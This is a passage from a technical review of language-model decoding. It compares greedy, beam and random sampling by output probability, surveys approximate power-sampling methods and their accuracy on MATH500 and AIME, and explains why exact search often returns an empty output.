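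This makes the random-draw test easier to pass as outputs get longer. A decoder that consistently favours probable tokens will leave the typical set and outscore nearly all draws, whether or not it gets near the mode. Suppose a poor decoder for the 100-flip coin chooses tails on every tenth flip. Its output scores −44.1, and the mode is almost 5,000 times as probable. Yet fewer than one draw in a million would outscore it, so it would pass a test with 1,000 draws almost every time.

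### Where real text departs from the coin

Real outputs vary in length, and shorter ones tend to have higher raw scores. Suppose a model's greedy reply has 200 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.9, for a score of −21. Suppose also that one draw in a hundred opens with a rarer token that leads to a ten-token reply. If the other tokens in that reply have the same mean probability, its score is about −5.7, which makes it millions of times as probable as the greedy reply. About ten of 1,000 draws would start that way. On prompts like this, random draws could easily find a more probable output than greedy decoding does.

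Tokens also depend on one another, so one unusual choice can affect the score of everything after it. Ott, Auli and colleagues give an example in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), using training data in which 1.1% to 2.0% of the "translations" were mostly copies of the source sentence. Their English–French model gave the first token of a copy a low probability, in line with how often copies occurred in the data. But after about three copied tokens, it was almost certain to continue copying. A draw that starts copying therefore loses probability on its first few tokens and very little afterwards.

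When an early choice affects the score of a whole passage in this way, the spread between draws can grow faster than the square root of the length. The best of N draws may then gain much more than in the coin example. A change late in an output can have a similar effect. Ahmed and Singh plot a model's uncertainty about the next token as it continues the prompt "The cat". In one continuation the text becomes repetitive and the uncertainty drops sharply, and in another it turns into gibberish and the uncertainty rises. A draw that gets stuck repeating itself loses little score per token from then on, so its total score may end up well above average.

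Greedy decoding always finds the mode in the coin example, because no flip affects another. In real text, tokens depend on one another, so greedy decoding can miss the mode, as it does in the toy model.

All of these differences favor the random draws, so the coin example probably overstates how far they fall behind, and the actual gap has to be measured. Many next-token distributions are also much more lopsided than 0.7 to 0.3. If the top token has a probability of 0.99, a random draw will almost always pick the same token as greedy decoding.

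### What draws from translation models show

In the closest thing to a direct test, Ott and colleagues drew 10,000 translations for each sentence in an English–French validation set and compared them with beam search outputs.

| Candidates per sentence | Share of the model's probability they cover |
|---|---|
| Beam search, width 5 | 14.6% |
| Beam search, width 200 | 22.4% |
| 10,000 random draws | 24.9% |

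Beam search with 200 candidates covered nearly as much probability as 10,000 random draws. With only five candidates, it still covered more than half as much as the draws did. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk* uses beam search to look for memorised text because it needs far fewer evaluations than random sampling.

Ott and colleagues also drew up to 10,000 outputs for each sentence and picked out the most probable one. As the number of draws grew, the average probability per token of this best draw reached about the level of beam search. Beam search chose probable tokens throughout, with only 20% below a probability of 0.7, whereas the tokens in ordinary draws were much less probable.

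This result is evidence that beam search finds probable outputs, but it doesn't show what share of random draws were more probable than the beam search output for each sentence. The comparison is also per token, and the beam search ranked outputs by a length-normalised score, so the comparison could miss a short draw with a higher raw score.

Eikema and Aziz (2020) asked a related question in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*: how often does the output of beam search turn up among random draws? They trained Transformers to translate German, Nepali and Sinhala to and from English. They had about 5.9 million training pairs for German but very few for Nepali and Sinhala. For each input, they took 1,000 random draws.

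| Inputs | Beam output was among the draws | Probability the draws covered | All 1,000 draws were different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training data, all languages | 54.3–92.2% of inputs | 16.4–57.8% | 3.3–37.0% of inputs |
| Test sets, English–German | 44.3–49.3% | 6.9–9.1% | 41.5–46.7% |
| Test sets, Nepali and Sinhala | 4.8–8.4% | 0.2–0.9% | 52.1–87.3% |

The ranges span languages and directions, and the coverage figures are averages over sentences. The draws covered nearly all of the probability for some held-out sentences and hardly any for others.

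An output with a probability of about 0.07% has an even chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 draws. On the English–German test sets, the beam output appeared for slightly under half of the inputs, so a typical beam output must have had a probability of roughly 0.07%. Most beam outputs on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets were far less probable. The model would almost never produce one of these outputs by random sampling, though a user who saw one might assume it was typical of what the model writes.

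Even if all 1,000 draws are different, the beam output could be more probable than every one of them and still be too rare to turn up. The lack of repeats does show that no single output has a large share of the probability. An output with a probability of 0.5% would come up at least twice in 1,000 draws about 96% of the time, so on these inputs even the mode probably has a probability below 0.5%.

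Random draws included at least one empty translation for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test inputs, depending on the language pair. For those inputs, only 1.2 of every 1,000 draws were empty on average. A probability near one in a thousand is still higher than that of most full translations of a long sentence, so many of these empty draws probably outscored the beam output. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most probable output is a poor summary of what such a model has learned. They recommend decisions based on the whole set of draws, such as minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to the others on average.

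### What is known about language models?

Evidence on general-purpose language models comes from studies of other questions, mostly how to get correct answers or measure uncertainty well. These studies compare greedy decoding, beam search and random draws, but they seldom compare how probable the outputs are under the model.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study "sharpening", which means shifting a model towards the outputs it already scores highest. One way to do this is best-of-N by score. In their tests on six tasks and seven models, best-of-N with 50 draws per prompt was often more accurate than greedy decoding.

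That would make sense if the best draws had higher scores than the greedy outputs, but the accuracy figures can't show that they did. A greedy output can have a higher score than all 50 draws and still be wrong. The draws also used about 50 times as much computation. The comparison shows that using more computation on draws can improve accuracy, but it doesn't test whether greedy decoding finds probable outputs efficiently.

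Aichberger and colleagues come closer to measuring scores. They propose measuring a model's uncertainty by the probability of its most probable output, the mode, where a lower probability means more uncertainty. Since finding the mode is usually too hard, they use the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the greedy output instead and call the measure G-NLL.

To check that greedy decoding is a good substitute, they built 2,000 artificial distributions meant to resemble those of language models. Each had a vocabulary of 20 tokens and outputs of four tokens, so there were only 160,000 possible outputs, few enough to score them all. They then compared the score of the mode, the most probable output, with the best score that each method found. Beam search, and even greedy decoding, came close to the mode's score with high probability.

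This measurement is direct, but it covers only very short outputs. Over four tokens, greedy decoding has few chances to pick a token that leads away from the most probable output. Random draws also do well at that length, just as 1,000 draws are almost certain to include the most probable sequence of ten coin flips. The result can't be extended to a reply of several hundred tokens.

Aichberger and colleagues tested this indirectly on real models. For each question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA, they generated one output using random sampling at several temperatures, greedy decoding, or beam search. They then checked how well the output's score predicted whether the model's answer was wrong. Scores from greedy outputs predicted errors significantly better than scores from sampled ones, and scores from beam search outputs did slightly better still. They take this as a sign that outputs closer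 to the most probable one give better estimates of uncertainty.

The ranking is what one would expect if beam search finds the most probable outputs, followed by greedy decoding and then random draws. But the test measures how well the scores predict errors, so the order of the scores themselves is an inference. The comparison is also confounded because the graded answer is the greedy output. The greedy score therefore belongs to the graded text, while a random draw's score usually belongs to some other text. This puts random draws at a disadvantage even if their scores are just as high. It can't explain why beam search did better than greedy decoding, although that difference was small.

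Error-prediction results also depend on how researchers decide which answers are right. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 measures of uncertainty on question-answering datasets. Its authors include the three researchers who proposed G-NLL. When they graded answers by averaging the verdicts of several language models, G-NLL was among the top three measures in 37.5% of cases. With the grading method that favoured it most, the figure was 68.8%. A ranking of decoders based on error prediction could also change with the grading method.

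### Ten beam outputs against ten draws

In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) compared ten candidates from beam search with ten random draws, using the same amount of computation for each method. They wanted to estimate how far a model's alternative answers disagree with the answer it gave, which is another measure of uncertainty. They tested six models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, with four to eight billion parameters, on six sets of short-answer questions.

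Random draws often repeat one another when answers are short. With Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, between 30% and 50% of the draws repeated an earlier one when the answer had two to four tokens. At eight tokens or more, about 17% did. Beam search candidates are all different, so ten of them cover more distinct answers than ten random draws. The beam search candidates gave better estimates of uncertainty on all six models, but in the tests by answer length, the advantage became negligible at about seven tokens.

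Fadeeva and colleagues also give a condition under which the beam candidates are supposed to be more accurate than the draws, which is that together they hold more than $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{10})$, or 84.2%, of the model's probability. But the proof uses an upper limit on the variance of the draws where it needs a lower limit. Suppose the ten candidates hold 85% of the probability and all agree with the model's answer, while all other outputs disagree with it completely. The true level of disagreement is then 15%. Beam search estimates it as zero, an error of 15 percentage points, while ten random draws are typically off by only about 11. A threshold of 10/11, or about 91%, would be safe.

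The 84.2% figure is still useful for judging search. On TriviaQA, 22.7% of questions passed it, as did 30% to 40% of those with answers of up to three tokens. If ten candidates hold that much probability, the best of them has at least 8.4%. As explained earlier, a beam of ten on raw scores can miss only a mode with a probability of about 9.1% or less. So on these questions, a mode that beam search missed could be at most about 8% more probable than the best candidate, which leaves random draws almost no room to do better.

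For longer outputs from current models, no published work appears to rank the greedy output among unmodified random draws. Zenn and Geiping's comparison of decoders comes nearest, but its best-of-N method seems to choose among low-temperature draws, which are biased towards probable tokens.

The missing experiment would be simple to run on an open model. For each prompt, researchers would decode greedily once, take 1,000 random draws, and count the draws that score higher than the greedy output. They would also need to report the length of each higher-scoring draw. The coin example suggests that greedy decoding should outscore nearly all draws of a similar length, so if any random draws score higher, many of them may be shorter replies. Outsiders can't run this experiment on frontier models that accept only their default sampling settings.

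## Can temperature and other sampling methods reach the most probable outputs?

Temperature, top-k and top-p all act on one token at a time, so lowering the temperature leads to the greedy output, which may not be the most probable one. Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole outputs, and would return the most probable output if the power were high enough. Exact power sampling is infeasible for long outputs. The approximate versions published in 2025 and 2026 usually give more accurate answers than low-temperature sampling on standard benchmarks, but they probably don't sample from the distribution they are designed for.

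### Sharpening one token at a time

In the toy model from earlier, the outputs ab, ba and bb have probabilities of 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29. At a temperature of 1/4, the first token is a with probability

$$\frac{0.40^4}{0.40^4+0.60^4} \approx 0.16$$

At a temperature of one, this probability was 0.40, so lowering the temperature has made the mode rarer. At a temperature of 0.1, the decoder returns the mode less than 2% of the time. Truncation can rule out the mode, ab, completely. Top-p sampling with p at 0.6 or below keeps only b as the first token, so it can never produce ab.

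Kempton and Burrell (2025) prove in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* that temperature sampling would converge to the most probable output as the temperature approaches zero if it rescaled probabilities once, over whole outputs, instead of at every token.

Their example of the difference uses top-k sampling with k = 2. After "The cat sat on", a model gives "a" a probability of 0.1 and "the" 0.3. The two most probable tokens after "a", one of which is "fence", have a probability of 0.1 each, and the two most probable after "the" have 0.6 and 0.2. The continuation "a fence" therefore has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the four continuations that remain after truncation add up to 0.26. Rescaling once raises the probability of "a fence" to 0.01/0.26, or 3.8%. Top-k sampling rescales at each step, which raises it to 0.1/0.4 × 0.1/0.2,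 or 12.5%.

The fence gains so much because rescaling raises probabilities most where truncation removed the most. After "a", the two surviving tokens held only 0.2 of the probability, so top-k multiplies their probabilities by 5. After "the", it multiplies them by only 1.25. Outputs that include positions where the model spread probability over many tokens therefore gain relative to outputs where it concentrated probability on a few.

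To measure this distortion, Kempton and Burrell had Llama 2-7B write 1,000 pairs of 100-token texts for each sampling method, starting from the word "The". For each pair, they calculated the ratio of the two texts' probabilities under both step-by-step and whole-output rescaling. The two ratios differed by a median factor of 74 at a temperature of 0.91, and at comparable settings by about 5,600 for top-k and 11 for top-p. A one-word prompt leaves a model unusually uncertain, so the distortion should be smaller when the prompt narrows down the answer. But people often use temperatures of 0.7 or 0.8, which distort more.

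### Sharpening whole outputs

The power distribution raises the probability of each complete output to a power $\alpha$ above one and rescales once:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 4$, an output that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. As $\alpha$ grows, all of the probability moves to the mode.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) proposed sampling from this distribution to improve reasoning. They note that people commonly confuse it with sampling at a temperature of $1/\alpha$, and prove that the two differ. The proof compares the weight each method gives to a next token $v$ before rescaling. Let $P(v, f)$ be the probability of $v$ followed by one particular future $f$, where $f$ is the rest of the output.

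$$\text{power distribution: } \sum_f P(v,f)^\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{low temperature: } \Big(\sum_f P(v,f)\Big)^\alpha$$

One is a sum of powers and the other is a power of a sum. They are equal if the token has only one possible future. If it has several, the sum of powers is smaller, so the power distribution penalises tokens whose probability is spread over many futures. In the toy model at power 4, the weights are:

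| First token | Power distribution | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40⁴ = 0.0256 | 0.40⁴ = 0.0256 |
| b | 0.312⁴ + 0.288⁴ = 0.0164 | 0.60⁴ = 0.1296 |
| Chance of starting with a | 61% | 16% |

No other temperature closes the gap. Sampling at a temperature below one produces an output starting with "a" less than 40% of the time, and even sampling at an infinitely high temperature would do so only half the time.

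The two methods agree when the uncertainty about later tokens is the same whatever comes first, as with the biased coin from the previous section. In other cases, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) show in another paper called *Reasoning with Sampling* that they can be arbitrarily far apart, even for outputs of two tokens. Suppose the first token is either *a*, with probability 0.1 and a single continuation, or *b*, with probability 0.9 and a thousand equally likely continuations. At power 4, the power distribution starts with *a* more than 99.99% of the time, while low-temperature sampling does so about once in 6,600 draws.

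At a fixed power, samples from the power distribution score close to the mode but are not necessarily the mode itself. For the coin, a power of 4 raises the chance of heads from 0.70 to 0.97. A sequence of 100 flips then scores −38.4 on average, compared with −35.7 for the mode and about −49 for the best of 1,000 random draws. But only 3.6% of these sequences are all heads, and with 1,000 flips practically none are.

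Kempton and Burrell describe an exact way to sample from the power distribution, which is to draw an output from the model, keep it with probability $P(y \mid x)^{\alpha-1}$, and otherwise try again. For the toy model at power 4, this takes an average of about 24 draws per output. If the mode has a probability of one in ten billion, it takes an average of at least $10^{30}$ draws at the same power, so practical samplers have to approximate the distribution.

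### Karan and Du's sampler

Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution when one can calculate only how probable two options are relative to each other. It starts with some text and repeatedly proposes a revision. Their version, with $\alpha = 4$, works as follows:

1. Extend the text by a block of up to 192 tokens, sampling from the model at a temperature of 1/4.
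2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far.
3. Keep everything before that position and sample a new ending, up to the end of the current block.
4. Replace the old version $y$ with the new version $y'$ with probability $A$, given below. Otherwise, keep the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then go back to step 1 until the output is complete.

$$A = \min\left(1,\; \frac{P(y')^\alpha}{P(y)^\alpha} \cdot \frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

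Here $q(y' \mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ when the current version is $y$. The first fraction favours whichever version is more probable under the model. The second corrects for low-temperature sampling proposing some endings much more often than others. The sum over all outputs, which nobody can calculate, cancels out of the ratio.

Suppose the current version in the toy model is ba and the sampler proposes ab. The first fraction is (0.40/0.312)⁴, or 2.7. Low-temperature sampling proposes ba 2.9 times as often as ab, so the ratio is about 7.9 and the sampler always switches. It accepts the reverse move only 13% of the time, so it spends most of its time on the mode, ab.

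With enough steps, the algorithm converges to the power distribution, but long texts can require exponentially many, and ten per block is very few. Zhou and colleagues point out that cutting at random positions is also inefficient. For example, a proof's first sentence might set up an induction, and a random cut will usually fall after it, so the algorithm rewrites only details. They instead cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, from 67.4% to 71.9%.

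Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens. This estimate is probably too low, because their approximation drops a term that matters for short outputs. A fuller formula in *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) gives about 12 times for the same settings. The sampler's steps also have to run one after another, which adds further delay.

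### Cheaper samplers

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, avoid the repeated revisions. They prove that the power distribution's weight for a token is its low-temperature weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the token's futures:

$$\zeta(v) = \sum_f P(f \mid v)^\alpha$$

In the toy model, *a* has only one future, so its factor is 1. The factor for *b* is 0.52⁴ + 0.48⁴ = 0.126. Multiplying *b*'s low-temperature weight of 0.1296 by this factor gives 0.0164, the weight in the table above.

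In a real model, Ji and colleagues estimate the factor by sampling. For each of eight candidates, they draw eight random continuations, called rollouts, raise each one's probability to the power $\alpha - 1$, and average the results. The exponent is $\alpha - 1$ rather than $\alpha$ because the draws already favour probable continuations. With so few rollouts the estimate is biased, so they correct it with the jackknife, which combines estimates that each leave out one rollout. Without this correction, accuracy fell by an average of 4.29%.

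Power-SMC reaches the same target without any rollouts. It writes 64 outputs in parallel at a temperature of $1/\alpha$ and gives each a weight, which it updates at every token:

$$w \leftarrow w \cdot \sum_v P(v \mid \text{text so far})^\alpha$$

Low-temperature sampling divides by this sum at each step, so multiplying by it undoes the distortion. When a few outputs hold most of the weight, the method copies the heavy ones, drops the light ones and makes the weights equal again. At the end, it picks one output at random, with probability proportional to its weight. In the toy model, about 16% of the outputs start with a and end with a relative weight of 1, while the rest start with b and end with 0.126. Outputs starting with a then hold 61% of the total weight, as they should.

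Azizi and colleagues timed these methods on four models with three to eight billion parameters. The exception is scalable power sampling, for which they give the range its developers reported.

| Method | Time on MATH500, relative to ordinary sampling |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1/4 | 0.9–1.2× |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 16–28× |
| Scalable power sampling | 2.5–3.5× |
| Power-SMC | 1.5–3.1× |

The last figure understates the computation because Power-SMC runs the model on 64 outputs at once. This is fast on a chip with spare capacity but would be slow on a busy server. *PreSTO* (2026) uses prefetching to speed up the Metropolis–Hastings version. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs a low-power chain to explore alongside a high-power one, and the two chains occasionally swap texts.

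### How accurate are the answers?

Karan and Du compared their sampler with ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic check. The GRPO models had trained on maths problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | GRPO |
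|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Most of power sampling's improvement over ordinary sampling comes from the low temperature alone, which accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Across the table, power sampling scores 3 to 15 points higher than low temperature alone. Its 60-point lead over GRPO in the last row is mostly due to GRPO training going badly, since it left Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming than before.

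Other researchers have also found power sampling more accurate than low temperature. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, Zhou and colleagues measured 62.3% accuracy for low temperature and 67.4% to 71.9% for four power samplers. Methods that need less compute are about as accurate as the original power sampler. Ji and colleagues report 70.8% for theirs on the same test, and Azizi and colleagues report 71.5% for Power-SMC.

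These comparisons leave out greedy decoding, and the benchmarks are fairly easy by current standards. In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested Karan and Du's sampler against greedy decoding in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, on benchmarks including AIME, a hard American maths competition with 30 problems a year. Their "sampling" baseline uses a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which makes it harder to beat than unmodified sampling.

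| Model and benchmark | Greedy | Sampling | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH500 | 71.80% | 71.10% | 73.45% | 84.37% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | 74.60% | 75.98% | 78.53% | 89.26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 46.80% | 46.15% | 49.65% | 59.27% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.33% | 9.58% | 13.75% | 22.92% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.33% | 20.83% | 20.42% | 26.25% |

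On MATH500, power sampling beat greedy decoding by 2 to 4 points, but reinforcement learning gained much more. On AIME 2025, power sampling with the smaller model beat ordinary sampling and roughly matched greedy decoding, which takes a small fraction of the computation. On the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, the same model scored 10.00% with either power sampling or ordinary sampling and 11.11% with greedy decoding.

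The AIME differences are small in absolute terms. Over eight runs of 30 problems, 13.75% is 33 correct answers and 9.58% is 23. Greedy decoding ran only once, so its 13.33% is four problems out of 30. The changes in text quality are clearer. Compared with ordinary sampling, power sampling raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Each token of repetitive text lowers the score only slightly, so a search for high scores may well produce repetition.

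The test may have been hard for the sampler. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens in 16 blocks, so a full block has about 512 tokens, compared with 192 in the original. They still used ten revisions per block, although Karan and Du warn that larger blocks need more revisions.

Zhou and colleagues found a gain from power sampling on AIME 2026, with 64 runs per problem and a limit of 6,144 tokens. With Qwen3-8B-Base, ordinary sampling scored 3.2%, low temperature 6.4%, Karan and Du's sampler 9.5% and their own version 10.3%. They did not test greedy decoding. Their score for ordinary sampling is also far below the 20.83% that Zhang and colleagues reported with the same model on the 2025 problems. The problems differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the prompts or settings also differ, in ways that matter more than the sampler. Power sampling may help most where ordinary sampling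 does badly.

Power sampling can also hurt self-consistency, which samples several answers and returns the most common one. Suppose three different correct solutions have a probability of 0.2 each and one wrong solution has 0.3. Ordinary samples favour the correct answer by two to one, but raising the probabilities to the power 4 gives the wrong solution 63% of the four solutions' total weight. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that power sampling lowered the accuracy of self-consistency in seven of nine tests, by up to 18.5 points. They also found that the same power barely changes the distribution for some prompts and nearly collapses it for others, because the scores of possible outputs are much more spread out on some prompts.

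### Do these samplers reach the power distribution?

Power samplers find outputs with higher scores than ordinary sampling. Karan and Du show this for the average score per token on MATH500, although outputs from the GRPO model score even higher under the original model. Zhou and colleagues show it for whole-output scores, and their power sampler also scores higher than low-temperature sampling. Neither comparison includes greedy outputs, so we don't know how often power sampling finds a more probable output than greedy decoding.

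Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that all three methods stop far short of the power distribution and act as searches for high-scoring text. The scores of two long passages often differ by tens of nats, so the choice of power hardly matters: even a modest power favors the higher-scoring passage almost every time. When they ran Power-SMC with 64 outputs, within 64 tokens the weight was concentrated on the equivalent of about eight of them. The outputs' scores barely changed as the power went from 1.5 to 4, though they should have risen.

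If that is right, a simpler search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues ran 16 low-temperature samples in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept the four with the highest scores and copied them. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, this search reached 70.0%, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling. Picking the best of 16 finished samples by average score per token reached 67.2%, so pruning during generation helped. But Zhou and colleagues found that their sampler usually beat picking the finished sample with the best average score when both methods generated about the same number of tokens, so simple selection doesn't explain all of the gain.

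Searching for high-scoring outputs is a reasonable way to look for the most probable one, but there is no guarantee of how close it will get. The outputs it finds are also not a fair sample from the power distribution.

Output length is another sign that the samplers don't reach the power distribution. Sharpening raw scores should favour shorter outputs, yet Karan and Du's sampler produced longer answers than ordinary sampling, averaging 679 tokens against 600. Talwar and colleagues tried to get closer to the power distribution by training models to match it. With the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, this gave the best accuracy of any method they tested, 78.4% on MATH500. With the base version, the outputs became so short that the team reported no accuracy. They conclude that the approximate samplers avoid these overly short outputs because they fail to converge.

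## What is the highest-scoring output when exact search finds it, and why is it often a bad one?

The highest-scoring output is often an empty text, containing only the end token. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel found that this was true for 70.7% of the instructions they gave LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model from 2023, and 7.7% for a version fine-tuned for conversation. The main reason seems to be that a good answer can be worded in an enormous number of ways, so each wording has a tiny probability, while an empty answer has only one form. Even a perfectly trained model could have this problem.

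### Exact search on a model with 7 billion parameters

Yoshida and colleagues used Stahlberg and Byrne's depth-first search, which drops a partial output as soon as it scores below the best complete one found so far. Memory was the obstacle on larger models. A transformer stores some intermediate results for every token it has read, to avoid recomputing them. This store is called the key-value cache. If the search keeps a full cache for every partial output on its current path, a path of 300 tokens needs 1 + 2 + … + 300 = 45,150 tokens' worth of cache. On the LLaMA models, the search often went hundreds of tokens deep.

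Most partial outputs on such a path have only one continuation worth exploring, so most of the stored caches are never needed again. Yoshida and colleagues therefore changed what the search stores:

1. For each partial output, keep only a small vector for its last token.
2. Pass the full cache on to the first continuation, and free it after use.
3. If the search comes back to try a second continuation, rebuild the full cache from the vectors along the path. This time, keep it for any later continuations.

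Memory then grows linearly, rather than quadratically, with the depth of an unbranched path. This made it possible to search 7-billion-parameter models on a single GPU.

### What the modes looked like

| Model | Task | Inputs | Empty modes | Typical probability of an empty output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 2,002 | 57.7% | 1 in 10,000 |
| GPT-2 (345M), fine-tuned | Writing the last sentence of a story | 1,571 | 28.7% | 1 in 2,000 |
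| LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 1,000 | 70.7% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Alpaca-7B | Following instructions | 1,000 | 16.0% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco-7B | Following instructions | 1,000 | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

The translation result is close to the 51.8% that Stahlberg and Byrne found in 2019. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on examples that always contain a full response, which probably explains why their most probable output is empty less often. LLaMA learned from web text, where stopping immediately can be correct.

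Empty outputs were the only common defect in the translation and story models' modes, but the LLaMA models had others. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was the placeholder tag "nooutput". Guanaco's mode was sometimes a phrase from the prompt, such as "guitar" in reply to "How should I learn guitar?". LLaMA's mode often repeated the whole prompt. When the search excluded empty outputs, 17.2% of LLaMA's modes were "\end{code}", a piece of LaTeX typesetting code.

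The good modes mostly came from questions with one short answer. When the question was the name of Google's email service, LLaMA's mode was "Gmail". *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida's thesis, rates nine of ten randomly chosen non-empty Alpaca modes as high quality. That rating is generous, because one of the nine lists seven exotic fruits but names durian and mangosteen twice, and another answers a request for popular alternative bands with just "1. Nirvana". A fluent mode can also be false. When asked for the first British instrumental to top the US charts, Alpaca gave a 15% probability to a sentence naming "Apache" by the Shadows, but the right answer is "Telstar" by the Tornados.

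Open-ended prompts were the most likely to have empty modes. For the prompt "Recite the Declaration of Independence", Alpaca's mode was the first 151 tokens of the preamble, but for a request for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, it was empty. Length can't be the whole explanation, because many good paragraphs would be shorter than 151 tokens. Unlike the Declaration, which has one correct wording, the paragraph could be written correctly in a vast number of ways.

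Yoshida and colleagues checked this by scoring five randomly sampled outputs per prompt. Low average scores indicate that a model spreads its probability over many outputs. For Alpaca and Guanaco, empty modes occurred almost only on prompts with low average scores. For LLaMA, they also occurred on prompts where the probability was more concentrated.

### How a perfect model can have a bad mode

Suppose a prompt has $N$ equally likely good outputs, and noise replaces a fraction $e$ of the training examples with one of $M$ bad outputs, chosen at random. A model that learns this distribution perfectly gives each good output a probability of $(1-e)/N$ and each bad one $e/M$. The mode is good as long as

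$$\frac{1-e}{N} > \frac{e}{M} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e < \frac{1}{1+N/M}$$

Yoshida and colleagues calculate how small $e$ must be for the mode to be a good output when there are ten bad ones. If the prompt is a simple sentence with 20 good translations, $e$ must be below 1/3. If the task is to write an abstract for a scientific paper, 100 independent choices between two wordings would give $2^{100}$ good outputs, and there might be that many. In that case, $e$ must be below about $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$.

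If one training example in a trillion is bad, each bad abstract has a probability of $10^{-13}$ and each good one about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Each bad abstract is therefore about $10^{17}$ times as probable as any good one. Exact search would return a bad abstract, even though someone sampling from the model would see one only once in a trillion draws.

The threshold is too strict because real wordings are not equally likely. But even if the best abstract were a thousand times as probable as the average one, $e$ would still have to be below about $10^{-26}$.

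Scattered errors have the opposite effect. If a training set consists of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled, a perfect model's stories contain ten misspellings on average. Only about one in 38,000 has none, since $0.9^{100} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-5}$. (The paper gives $10^{-100}$, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.) At each word the correct spelling is more probable than any particular error, so the mode has no misspellings, and searching for it gives cleaner text than sampling.

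Sampling and search therefore need different safeguards. Low temperature and truncation remove much of the scattered noise from samples. Length normalisation protects search against empty outputs, but not against copies of the source sentence, because a copy is about as long as a real translation.

A mode can also be unrepresentative without being bad. In an example from the thesis, each position in a four-word sentence has one common word with a probability of 10% and 90 rare words with 1% each. The mode consists of the four common words, but 66% of sampled sentences contain no common word. Aboulalaâ considers such predictable text a reason to avoid the mode, since it carries almost no information. That is a drawback in a story, but according to the thesis, standard wording may be appropriate in a technical manual.

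### Four explanations

An empty output is the most probable output only when every good output has a lower probability. Researchers disagree about what causes this and whether better training would fix it.

**Training one token at a time.** Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, asked why their system for suggesting chat replies favoured short ones, even after billions of training examples. The system was trained one token at a time, so training never compared complete replies. Suppose the right reply has ten tokens and a wrong one has a single token. Training raises the probability of the right first token above that of the wrong one, but there is little left to gain once it is clearly ahead, say at 0.8 against 0.2. If the other nine tokens have a probability of 0.85 each, the right reply has a probability of $0.8 \times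 0.85^9 \approx 0.19$, which is less than the wrong reply's 0.2.

Sountsov and Sarawagi tested this on artificial data in which the best long sequence always had a probability of 0.54 and the short one 0.40. With regularisation, which keeps a model's parameters small, a model trained token by token could not rank the long sequence first if that sequence had more than two tokens, but the problem disappeared without regularisation. They accept that a model with unlimited data and capacity would have no such bias.

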